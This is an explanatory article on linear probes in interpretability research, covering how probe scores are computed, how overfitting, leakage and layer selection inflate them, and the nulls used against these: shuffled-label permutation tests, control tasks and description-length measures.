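# Linear probes and their noise floor: when a probe score shows what a model represents

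## What does a linear probe measure?

A linear probe is a small classifier or regressor that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to predict a variable, such as whether a sentence is true or a city's location. Training the probe does not change the network. If the probe predicts the variable well on examples it wasn't trained on, researchers usually conclude that the network "represents" the variable. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which probes language models for signs of error, calls probing the standard way to make that claim testable.

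Probes take little compute, and for about a decade they have been among the main tools of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method to studies from 2015 that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings (fixed vectors that stand for words). A probe's score is hard to interpret on its own. Belinkov gives the example of a probe that scores 87.8 and asks, "Is that a high/low number?" The answer depends on what the same procedure would score if the network didn't represent the property, which is harder to determine than it seems.

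### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each position in the input. An activation with n numbers is a point in n-dimensional space.

Most current language models are transformers. They split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running vector for each token, known as the residual stream. Each layer adds to this vector instead of replacing it. Leaving out some normalisation steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write layer $\ell$ as

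$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The attention module (Attn) brings in information from other tokens. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) is a small network that works on each token's vector separately. So the activation after layer 12 is the token's starting vector plus what twelve attention modules and twelve MLPs have added to it. Llama-3.1-8B, an open Meta model used in many probing studies, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions.

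### Building a probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) use the standard method in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. They run statements like "The city of Paris is in France" through a model and save the residual stream at the final token, the full stop, where attention could have gathered information from the whole sentence. They label each saved activation $h$ with $y = 1$ if the statement is true and $y = 0$ if it is false. At every layer, they fit a linear classifier on one part of the data and score it on the held-out rest.

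For a yes-or-no variable the classifier is normally a logistic regression:

$$p(y=1 \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Fitting means choosing the weight vector $w$ and the offset $b$ that minimise the average of $-y\log p - (1-y)\log(1-p)$, often with a penalty $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$ that keeps the weights small. With more than two classes, a matrix replaces $w$ and the softmax function replaces $\sigma$. For a numerical variable such as latitude, the probe is a least-squares regression, $\hat y = w \cdot h + b$, fitted by minimising $\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2$, often with the same penalty.

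Three scores are common:

- **Accuracy** is the share of held-out examples that the probe classifies correctly.
- **R²** is $1 - \sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2 / \sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2$, the share of the variable's variance that the probe explains: 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the mean, and negative values are worse than that.
- **AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly picked positive example gets a higher probe output than a randomly picked negative one: 0.5 is chance, 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 a perfectly reversed one.

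### Four points and one line

Suppose, to have something small enough to check by hand, that an activation has only two dimensions and that a model produces these four:

| Statement | Activation | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (3, 1) | true |
| Paris is in Australia | (2, 0) | false |
| Paris is not in Australia | (1, 3) | true |
| Paris is not in France | (0, 2) | false |

No cut-off on either coordinate alone separates the true statements from the false ones, because on each coordinate one false statement has the value 2 and one true statement has the value 1. The sum of the coordinates is 4 for both true statements and 2 for both false ones, so the line $h_1 + h_2 = 3$ separates them. A logistic probe with $w = (1,1)$ and $b = -3$ gives the true statements a probability of 0.73 and the false ones 0.27. Tripling $w$ and $b$ keeps the same line but changes the probabilities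 to 0.95 and 0.05. When a line separates the data perfectly, the loss keeps falling as the weights grow, which is why the penalty matters. Least squares does just as well here, since $\hat y = \tfrac12 h_1 + \tfrac12 h_2 - 1$ fits all four labels exactly, and accuracy, AUROC and R² are all 1.

With only these four points, a probe could get a perfect training score for almost any variable. There are sixteen ways to label the points "true" or "false", and in fourteen of them a line can separate the true points from the false ones. The two exceptions label one pair of opposite corners of the rectangle "true" and the other pair "false". This is why probes need to be tested on held-out data.

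### The first probes on image networks

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers that take readings at many points in a network without disturbing it. They trained probes on successive layers of ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, to predict the category. The probes' error was 0.99 at the raw image, 0.94 after the first block of layers and 0.31 after the last, and it fell at almost every step between.

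Some of that fall in error may come from later probes receiving more numbers. To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio averaged each channel over the whole image, so the probe at the input received 3 numbers and the probe at the last block received 2,048. But the error also fell from 0.77 to 0.51 over six successive blocks that all had 1,024 channels.

The probes improved with depth even though each layer is computed from the one before and so cannot contain more information about the photograph's category. This limit is the data processing inequality of information theory. Alain and Bengio attribute the improvement to the network rearranging information into a form that a linear classifier can use. In the most literal sense, then, a probe measures how easily a linear map can extract a variable, not how much information about it is present.

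Probe error can fall across layers even in an untrained network. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, it dropped from 8% to 2% while the weights were still random.

### Concept directions and the linear representation hypothesis

In the four-point example, the step from the false statement to the true one is $(1,1)$ in both pairs. A vector like this is a concept direction, the direction in activation space along which a variable changes. The simplest way to estimate one is to subtract the mean activation of one class from the mean of the other, here $(2,2) - (1,1) = (1,1)$.

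The idea became popular through word embeddings. In 2013, researchers noticed that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if the embedding contained a direction for gender. The linear representation hypothesis is the more general claim that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, that all features are directions, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version has known counterexamples. For instance, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of the features it covers. Barez and colleagues call the hypothesis a useful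 approximation that holds in some settings.

Lee and colleagues argue that people should stop asking whether the hypothesis is true in general, because a claim of linear representation is only well defined once it specifies a model, a layer, a feature and a dataset. The survey gives an example from 2023, when Neel Nanda and colleagues trained probes on a network that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were only 62–75% accurate. When the researchers relabelled the same pieces as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99%. Anyone who had tried only the black-and-white labels might have concluded that the network had no linear representation of the board.

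A probe's weight vector $w$ and a concept direction are different kinds of object, as Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. A concept direction is a displacement between activations, while a weight vector is a rule for computing a readout from an activation. Both are lists of 4,096 numbers in a model like Llama-3.1-8B, and people often treat them as interchangeable, but they respond differently to a change of coordinates. If we double the first coordinate of all four points above, the concept direction becomes $(2,1)$, while the weights that give the same readout become $(0.5, 1)$. The cosine similarity between the two vectors (the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for parallel vectors) drops from 1 to 0.8, although the statements and the quality of the prediction haven't changed.

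### Three claims that people rest on one score

A high probe score tends to turn up as support for three claims:

1. The variable can be read from the activations.
2. The network encodes the variable in the same way across contexts.
3. The network uses the variable to produce its output.

A held-out score bears directly only on readability. The other two can fail while the score stays perfect.

Shared encoding can fail, as the four points show if we swap the activations of the two negated statements, so that "Paris is not in Australia" sits at $(0,2)$ and "Paris is not in France" at $(1,3)$. A probe can still separate true from false within each pair. But the direction from false to true is now $(1,1)$ for the plain statements and $(-1,-1)$ for the negated ones, so a probe fitted to the plain pair gets both negated statements wrong. That probe detects whether the sentence mentions Paris together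 with its own country.

Something very similar happens in real models. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on plain statements about cities, and it was near-perfect on such statements from layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B onwards. On negated statements, the same probe had an AUROC of about 0 in layers 4 to 10, so it ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. This reversal disappeared in the middle layers. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a similar failure between two question-answering datasets. Probes trained on TruthfulQA scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval, while a probe trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99.

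A probe can fail to transfer even when a shared direction exists. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that one probe trained on a single kind of lying fell to an AUROC of about 0.28 on other kinds of true and false statement, but that training on all the kinds together produced a direction that worked well on every one. A space with thousands of dimensions can contain both a shared direction and directions specific to one kind. According to *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026), researchers are still studying whether factual correctness has one linear direction in language models. The cosine similarity between the concept directions from two contexts is a more direct measure than transfer. Yang, Saxe and Latham call it the abstraction score in *How are linear representations learned?* (2026).

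Even if a probe finds information in a model's activations, the model may not use it. As Barez and colleagues note, information can be left over from earlier processing without any later layer using it. Testing whether the model uses information requires an intervention, which means changing activations while the model runs and observing the effect on its output. For example, a researcher might add a truth direction to the activation of a false statement and check whether the model now labels the statement true.

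In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) did this with LLaMA-2-13B, an older Meta model. They took two directions from the same statements about cities, one from a logistic regression and one from a difference of class means, and tried both on statements about Spanish vocabulary. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true ones, the logistic direction scored 0.13 and the difference of means scored 0.77. Yet the two probes classified the Spanish statements with about equal accuracy.

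### Why a score needs a null

Each of the three claims needs a null, which is a specific description of how things would be if the claim were false. The noise floor is the score that the same procedure would return if the null were true. A raw probe score is hard to interpret until it has been compared with a noise floor. For example, Garg (2026) argues in *How High Is 0.6?* that a probe that explains 60% of a variable's variance (R² = 0.6) may be recovering only information that was already available in the input, before the network computed anything.

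The crudest null for testing whether a probe can read information from a model's activations is chance. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports 51.5% accuracy at sorting a language model's failures on medical tasks into three kinds, compared with 34.6% for a random control. The activations therefore carry some signal, but this does not show that the model worked out the distinction itself, because simple features of the questions might also predict it. Ruling that out requires a different null.

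A claim that a model uses a shared encoding for two properties should be tested by comparing the cosine similarity of their probe directions with that of directions fitted to unrelated labels. Directions fitted to unrelated labels may be more similar than random ones, because real activations are not spread evenly in all directions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions almost always have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero, so comparing against them makes even a modest similarity look remarkable.

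Interventions also need a null. Marks and Tegmark extracted a second difference-of-means direction from likely and unlikely continuations of text unrelated to truth. Adding this direction to false statements to make the model label them true scored 0.70, compared with 0.77 for the direction from true and false statements about cities. The gap was wider when the aim was to make the model label true statements false, at 0.54 compared with 0.90. The likelihood direction may work partly because truth and likelihood correlate at 0.95 in the Spanish test statements. On that test set, an effect of 0.77 is weak evidence that the model uses truth in particular.

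## What does a probe score when there is nothing to find?

The simplest null hypothesis is that the labels are unrelated to the activations, as if someone had labelled each statement "true" or "false" by tossing a coin. A probe can then still score 100% on its training statements. On new statements it should score about 50%, but sampling error, the choice of layer and how the researchers split the data can all change the score.

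### Why training accuracy is uninformative

In the four-point example, a line could separate fourteen of the sixteen possible labellings. Thomas Cover published a general formula for this count in 1965. Take $p$ points in $N$ dimensions, and count the labellings for which some plane through the origin has all the "true" points on one side and all the "false" points on the other. If the points are in general position, meaning that any $N$ or fewer of them are linearly independent, the count is

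$$C(p,N) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\binom{p-1}{i}.$$

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives this by adding the points one at a time. Suppose we have a separable labelling of $p$ points and add another point. If some separating plane passes through the new point, we can tilt that plane slightly to put the point on either side, so the labelling extends in two ways. Otherwise it extends in only one. Forcing the plane through a given point uses up one dimension, so $C(p,N-1)$ of the labellings extend in two ways, and

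$$C(p+1,N) = C(p,N) + C(p,N-1).$$

Starting from $C(1,N)=2$, this recursion gives the formula.

A probe has an offset $b$, so its plane doesn't have to pass through the origin. Appending a constant 1 to every activation has the same effect and adds one dimension. So for four points in two dimensions, $N$ is 3, and $C(4,3) = 2(1+3+3) = 14$, as before.

Dividing $C(p,N)$ by $2^p$ gives the share of labellings that a probe can separate. This share is also the probability of getting fewer than $N$ heads in $p-1$ tosses of a fair coin. It is 1 when $p \le N$, and *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) notes that it is exactly one half when $p = 2N$. For activations with 4,096 dimensions, $N$ is 4,097, and the share falls very abruptly around 8,194 points:

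| Training examples | Share of labellings a probe can separate |
|---|---|
| up to 4,097 | 100% |
| 8,000 | 98.5% |
| 8,194 | 50% |
| 8,400 | 1.2% |

Many probing studies are in the first row. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes to tell right from wrong answers to medical questions. They used 800 training examples, and one of their models, Llama-3-8B, has 4,096 dimensions. With so many fewer examples than dimensions, and the points in general position, a probe with a weak enough penalty can get 100% training accuracy on any labels.

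Regression has the same problem. A least-squares probe with 4,096 inputs and an offset can fit any 4,097 numbers exactly. With $n > 4{,}097$ examples, its training R² on shuffled labels averages $4096/(n-1)$, so with 8,193 examples we'd expect a training R² of 0.5 from noise alone.

Real activations may not be in general position. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, point out that this assumption usually fails when data concentrate on a low-dimensional structure. They show that if the points span only $r$ dimensions, a plane can separate at most $C(p,r)$ labellings. If a set of activations (with the appended 1) spanned only 500 dimensions, then at most half of all labellings of 1,000 examples would be separable, and a perfect training score on several thousand examples would be very unlikely with random labels. But activations that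 vary even slightly in the remaining directions still span them, and a probe with large enough weights can exploit that variation. Testing the probe on held-out data is much easier than working out how many labellings it could fit.

### How far luck can carry a held-out score

If a probe has accuracy $a$ on the whole population, its measured accuracy on $n$ independent test items has a standard error of $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. For a probe with no signal and 200 balanced test items, that is $\sqrt{0.25/200}$, or about 3.5 percentage points, so scores from 43% to 57% are consistent with chance. Many researchers use cross-validation, which divides the data into several folds and tests on each in turn, and report the spread of scores across folds as an error bar. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, found that this spread strongly understates the real uncertainty, which was about ±10 points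 with 100 samples in simple experiments related to brain imaging.

Researchers often probe every layer and report the best score, which inflates the result further. If 32 layers gave independent scores, and none had any signal, the best would average about 57% on 200 test items and would exceed 60% about one time in twenty. The chance that at least one layer passes an uncorrected 5% significance test would be $1-0.95^{32}$, or 81%. Neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream, so their scores are correlated and the real inflation is smaller, by an amount that's hard to work out in advance.

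A probe can score well above chance even when there is nothing to find. When Mishra and colleagues trained probes on shuffled labels, the AUROC averaged 0.488 over all layers, but the best layer reached 0.622. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers in the test set, the standard error of a chance-level AUROC is about 0.04, so that layer was about three standard errors above chance. Anyone who saw only that layer would have mistaken its score for a real finding. Part of the excess may come from shuffling only the training labels. A probe fitted to noise can accidentally point partly along the real truth direction, or against it, and so score above or below chance on the real test labels.

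### The permutation test

A permutation test measures the noise floor by running the experiment on shuffled labels. Ojala and Garriga (2010), in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, use it to assess whether a classifier has found real class structure in the data. For a probe, it goes like this:

1. Fix the whole procedure: the split, the penalty, the layers to try and the rule for choosing one of them. Run it on the real labels and record the final score.
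2. Shuffle the labels and leave the activations where they are.
3. Run the whole procedure again, training included, and record the final score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are $m$ shuffled scores.
5. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as the real one. If there are $b$ of them, the p-value is $(b+1)/(m+1)$.

People sometimes skip the retraining in step 3 and shuffle only the test labels. According to *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016), this tests only whether one trained classifier differs from chance, while retraining tests whether any classifier that differs from chance can be learned.

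Rerunning the whole procedure also corrects for the choice of layer, because we pick the best layer again for each shuffle. Suppose the best of 32 layers scores 61% on the real labels, and the best layer scores at least 61% in 24 of 999 shuffles. Then $p = 25/1000 = 0.025$. If we had instead used the layer that scored best on the real labels for every shuffle, perhaps only one shuffle would have reached 61%, and we would have reported $p = 0.002$.

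There are two other ways to handle the choice of layer. One is to test each layer separately and divide the significance threshold by the number of layers (the Bonferroni correction). With 32 layers, the threshold becomes $0.05/32 \approx 0.0016$, which takes at least 639 shuffles to reach. The other is to choose the layer on validation data and score it once on an untouched test set, as *Knowing Before Answering* (Huq, Child and colleagues, 2026) did.

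The "+1" in the p-value matters when there are many tests. Under the null, the real score is equally likely to have any rank among the $m+1$ scores, so the probability that at most $b$ shuffled scores match or beat it is $(b+1)/(m+1)$. Many people compute $b/m$ instead, which can be exactly zero. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) gives the example of testing 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 will get a p-value of zero, and no correction for multiple testing can remove them. The same would happen with 30,000 individual neurons.

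P-values are also coarse when there are few shuffles. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), which follows a small language model through its training, used 20 shuffles per category. The smallest possible p-value was therefore $1/21 \approx 0.048$, so a result could be significant at the 5% level only if the real score exceeded all 20 shuffled scores.

### When the classes are unequal

If 90% of the statements in a dataset are true, a probe that always answers "true" has an accuracy of 90%. *Neuronal Decoding of Decisions in Multidimensional Feature Space* compares this strategy with guessing randomly in proportion to the class frequencies. If the larger class has share $q$, always guessing it gives an accuracy of $q$, while proportional guessing gives $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, which is 82% here. A probe with 85% accuracy would therefore do better than proportional guessing but worse than always answering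 "true".

Balanced accuracy avoids the ambiguity. It averages the accuracy on true statements and the accuracy on false ones, so both kinds of guessing score 50%. AUROC also stays at 0.5 under the null, whatever the class sizes. A permutation test gives a suitable floor for any of these measures without a formula for chance, because shuffling the labels doesn't change the class sizes. It also helps with held-out R², where the floor is usually below 0 because a probe that has fitted noise does worse than guessing the mean.

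### Leakage between related examples

So far the test examples have been unrelated to the training examples. Suppose instead that a dataset has 100 facts, each in four paraphrases with the same label, and that we split the 400 statements at random. Nearly every test statement will have a paraphrase in the training set. The probe can then score well by learning each fact's label, even if the activations contain no information about truth.

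Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures*, studied classifiers for Parkinson's disease that use many records from each participant. If one person's records are in both the training and test sets, the classifier can identify the person instead of the disease. To detect this, they shuffle the labels by participant, so that all of one person's records still share a label. A classifier that recognises people can still beat chance on the shuffled labels, so a null distribution centred well above 0.5 is a sign of leakage.

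Shuffling the labels record by record hides the leakage. One person's records then have conflicting labels, so recognising the person doesn't help, and the shuffled scores fall back to 0.5. Likewise, with the paraphrases, an ordinary shuffled-label control would score at chance even if the real score came entirely from memorised facts. The shuffle has to treat each group as a unit. When each fact comes in one true and one false version, as in the data of Mishra and colleagues, this means swapping the two labels within randomly chosen facts.

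It is better to prevent the leakage by keeping related examples on the same side of the split. Mishra and colleagues did this for the two versions of each fact, and Huq and colleagues did it for the three versions of each question. Mishra and colleagues also kept each pair together when computing confidence intervals, because treating the two versions as independent would have made the intervals too narrow.

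### Scores below chance

Leakage can also push a score below chance. With 100 true and 100 false statements, we might test a probe on each statement after training it on the other 199. Holding out a true statement leaves 99 true and 100 false statements in the training set. If the probe has no signal to learn from and predicts the more common class, it will label the held-out statement "false". It will likewise label each held-out false statement "true", so its accuracy will be 0%.

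Larger test sets have a milder version of the problem. Say a balanced dataset has ten statements about Peru, five of them true. If five true and three false ones land in the training set, the probe may learn that statements about Peru tend to be true, but the two left for testing are both false. Because the dataset is exactly balanced and we split it without replacement, any surplus of true statements in training leaves an equal deficit in testing. Balancing the classes in each fold fixes the first example but not this one. Chance imbalances like this matter less when there are more statements about each country.

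The most extreme case is a pair of examples with the same activation and opposite labels. Such pairs probably explain a strange result in Hong and Quan (2026). *To See or To Please* trained probes on nine vision-language models, which take an image and a text, to detect whether the model had received a real image or a black one. The same 1,000 questions appeared in both conditions. In eight models, the probe's accuracy was at least 99.6% from the first layer, but in Llama-3.2-11B-Vision it started at 19%, well below the 50% expected by chance, and reached 100% by layer 4.

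Chance in this task is 50%, so the 19% that Hong and Quan describe as chance is well below it. In this model the image probably hasn't affected the text tokens yet at the first layer, so the two versions of a question have identical activations there. If the five folds split the data item by item, about 80% of test items had their other version in the training set with the opposite label, and a probe that had partly memorised those versions would get most of these test items wrong. Keeping both versions in the same fold would have given exactly 50%, because the probe must answer both the same way and is right about one of them. The later layers' results aren't in doubt, since the split could only have made the task harder there.

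When the training and test data come from the same dataset, a score far below chance usually points to a problem with the split. Such a score can be a real finding when the probe is trained in one context and tested in another, as with the truth probes that ranked negated statements backwards.

### Shuffled-label controls in recent studies

Recent studies that report this control have mostly found scores close to chance, as they should be. Huq and colleagues gave language models a question and five documents, and trained probes to classify whether the documents answered the question, lacked the answer, or contradicted each other. With the real labels, accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 across models. With shuffled labels, it averaged 0.332 over 13 models, with a standard deviation of 0.013. Chance is 0.333, and sampling error alone would give a standard deviation of about 0.012 on the 1,435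 test items.

Hong and Quan took 1,000 activations, all from real images, and randomly gave half of them one label and half the other. In three models, probe accuracy averaged 0.486, 0.485 and 0.478 over the layers, and no layer exceeded 0.53. On the real task, the best layers reached at least 0.99. The random-label averages are all slightly below 0.5, which might be an effect of splitting a balanced set or just luck, since all the layers of a model share one random labelling.

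These controls make overfitting a very poor explanation for the real scores. A control that shuffles whole groups can also rule out leakage. But shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and everything that correlates with them. If the true statements in a dataset are shorter than the false ones, a probe that uses only length will score well on the real labels and at chance on the shuffled ones, just as a probe that detects truth would. For this reason, *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) pairs its shuffled-label control with a classifier given only short character sequences from the text.

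A restricted shuffle can control for a confound that researchers already suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict success from activations at different positions in a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering). Some positions may have higher success rates than others, so a probe could score well just by detecting the position. The study therefore includes a control that shuffles labels only among activations at the same position. If half the activations come from early positions with a 20% success rate and half from late positions with an 80% rate, a probe that uses only position will be 80% accurate. This would look like a strong result against an ordinary shuffle, which would put the floor at 50%. A shuffle within positions preserves both success rates and puts the floor at about 80%.

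*Learning to Read Out* does the same with several variables at once, shuffling word-category labels only among tokens of similar frequency, length and type. Each extra variable leaves fewer tokens to shuffle among, and the method can't correct for a variable that nobody recorded.

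## How much of the score is the probe's own learning?

A probe trained to predict parts of speech from a language model's activations could learn to detect the word "dog" and label it a noun, as in the training data. It would then score well on new sentences even if the model represented nothing about grammar. An ordinary shuffle of the labels doesn't expose this, because it gives each occurrence of "dog" its own random label, leaving no consistent label for the probe to learn.

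### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how far a probe can get by memorising words. They studied ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent layers, and the task of giving each word in a sentence one of 45 part-of-speech tags. They built the control task like this:

1. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one tag at random, in proportion to how common the tags are in the real data.
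2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the context. If "dog" draws "past-tense verb", it is a past-tense verb in every sentence.
3. Train a new probe of the same kind on these labels and score it on held-out sentences.

The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, and one word's tag can't be predicted from another's. To do well, a probe has to identify each word from its activation and memorize its tag. It can only guess the tags of words that weren't in the training data. The highest possible control accuracy is therefore the share of held-out tokens whose word occurred in training, plus chance accuracy on the rest.

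Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang's results for part-of-speech tagging, in per cent, include:

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

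The probes' accuracies on real tags are almost identical, but the larger MLP (here a probe with one hidden layer) learned made-up tags nearly as well as real ones. Cutting it to 10 hidden units lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points on real tags and 12.2 points on made-up tags. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way to keep probes simple, but it didn't reliably help. In an MLP with two hidden layers, it lowered selectivity from 4.2 to 3.4.

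### Equal accuracy, different selectivity

A hypothetical dataset illustrates what selectivity can detect. Half its tokens are nouns and half are verbs. Each word is always a noun or always a verb, and 90% of held-out tokens are words that occurred in training.

Probe A uses a single noun–verb direction and labels 95% of tokens correctly, both for words it saw in training and for words it didn't. Probe B identifies the words it saw in training and repeats their training labels, which is correct for all of those tokens, 90% of the total. It guesses on the other 10% and gets half of them right, so its accuracy is also $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.95$.

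For the control task, we label each word by tossing a coin. B's method works as well as before, so B scores 95% again and has a selectivity of 0. A has only one direction, and random labels for thousands of words won't line up with it. A therefore scores about 50%, for a selectivity of 45 points.

A's result is evidence that the activations separate nouns from verbs, but B's is not, since B would score 95% whether or not the activations separated them. A more direct way to tell the probes apart is to test them on words that never appear in the training data. A would still score 95% on those words, while B would score 50%.

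### The data-processing objection

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that researchers shouldn't weaken their probes at all. If we want to know how much information the activations $R$ contain about the tags $T$, the natural measure is mutual information:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T\mid R).$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about a tag, in bits, and $H(T\mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once we know the activation. A probe's expected loss on new data is never below $H(T\mid R)$, so $H(T)$ minus that loss is a lower bound on the mutual information. The probe with the lowest expected loss gives the tightest bound, however large the probe is. On this view, there is no difference between finding linguistic structure in the activations and learning the task.

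But the same argument implies that mutual information can't tell us much about the network. The network computes its activations from the sentence $S$, so by the data processing inequality, $I(T;R) \le I(T;S)$. If every sentence gets different activations, which is almost certain with vectors of real numbers, then we could in principle reconstruct the sentence from them. The inequality then holds in the other direction too, and

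$$I(T;R) = I(T;S).$$

The equality holds for any scheme that gives each sentence its own code, including a trained network and an untrained one that keeps sentences distinct. A perfect probe would therefore measure how well sentences determine parts of speech, which is a property of language.

Real probes can miss information that a model's activations contain. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT, a transformer from 2018, with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context. BERT's activations identify the word and also carry context, so they must contain at least as much information about its part of speech as fastText's vectors do. Yet the estimates were higher for BERT in only five of eleven languages, and in Turkish BERT came out 4.2% behind. Since BERT's activations can't actually contain less information, the probes must have failed to extract some of it. Pimentel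 and colleagues concluded that researchers need a rigorous definition of how easy information is to extract, and left that to future work.

They also criticised control tasks. The ideal solution to a control task is a look-up table, and they saw no reason to penalise memorisation, since learning words is part of learning a language. They preferred to keep the real labels and degrade the activations, for example by replacing each one with a vector that depends only on the word. The disagreement may matter little in practice, because *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) found, in theory and in experiments, that the two kinds of control are equivalent as long as the control is randomised.

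### Description length

One way to define ease of extraction is to count how much the probe has to learn. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels. She wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label probability $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 1 bit when $p = 0.5$ and 0.15 bits when $p = 0.9$. But Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, so the message must also include the bits he needs to get one.

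The online code does this without sending any weights. Alice sends the first block of labels at $\log_2 K$ bits each, where $K$ is the number of classes. She and Bob then train identical probes on those labels, and she uses the probe to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. With blocks $B_1, \dots, B_m$, the total is

$$L = |B_1|\log_2 K + \sum_{k=2}^{m}\;\sum_{j\in B_k}\log_2\frac{1}{q_{k-1}(y_j\mid h_j)},$$

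where $|B_1|$ is the number of labels in the first block, and $q_{k-1}(y_j\mid h_j)$ is the probability that a probe trained on the first $k-1$ blocks gives to the correct label $y_j$ for activation $h_j$.

Take 800 true-or-false labels, and suppose a probe picks up one variable quickly but has to memorise another case by case. The costs in bits might be:

| Labels sent | Probe trained on | Quickly learned variable | Memorised variable |
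|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | nothing | 100 × 1 = 100 | 100 × 1 = 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 labels | 100 × 0.3 = 30 | 100 × 0.9 = 90 |
| 201–400 | 200 labels | 200 × 0.2 = 40 | 200 × 0.7 = 140 |
| 401–800 | 400 labels | 400 × 0.1 = 40 | 400 × 0.1 = 40 |
| Total | | 210 | 370 |

In the last block, the probes predict both variables equally well, so their final scores would show no difference. The code for the second variable's labels is 160 bits longer because the probe needed more examples to predict them that well. Without a probe, either set of labels would take 800 bits to encode.

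Voita and Titov measured code length on Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using an MLP probe with two hidden layers. On ELMo's first recurrent layer, the real tags took 96 kilobits to encode and the control tags 515, while a code that treated all 45 tags as equally likely would have needed about 5,095. The difference between code length and accuracy was clearest at the embedding layer, which represents each word without its context. There the probe was 93.7% accurate on the real tags and 96.3% on the control tags, a selectivity of −2.6, yet the real tags took 173 kilobits and the control tags 302. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe designs, and the real tags had the shorter code in all ten.

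They also tried a variational code, which explicitly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights and removes unneeded units during training. At the embedding layer, the probe for the real tags kept 33 and 49 units in its two hidden layers, and the probe for the control tags kept 214 and 137. The two codes gave similar description lengths, although one depends mainly on how much data the probe needs and the other on the probe's size.

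Both code lengths depend on the researcher's choices, though. The variational code requires a prior distribution over weights, and Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) point out in *Pareto Probing* that a researcher can choose a prior that favours particular probes. The online code depends on the training algorithm and the size of the dataset. If we added 10,000 more labels to the example at 0.1 bits each, the totals would become 1,210 and 1,370 bits, and the code for the memorised variable would be only 13% longer instead of 76%. Description lengths are therefore comparable only when the dataset and the training procedure are the same.

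### Usable information

Another way to define ease of extraction is to specify in advance what the probe may compute. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a predictive family $\mathcal V$, a set of permitted predictors such as all logistic probes. The family must allow predictors to ignore their input. Its usable information, or $\mathcal V$-information, is

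$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X), \qquad H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\big],$$

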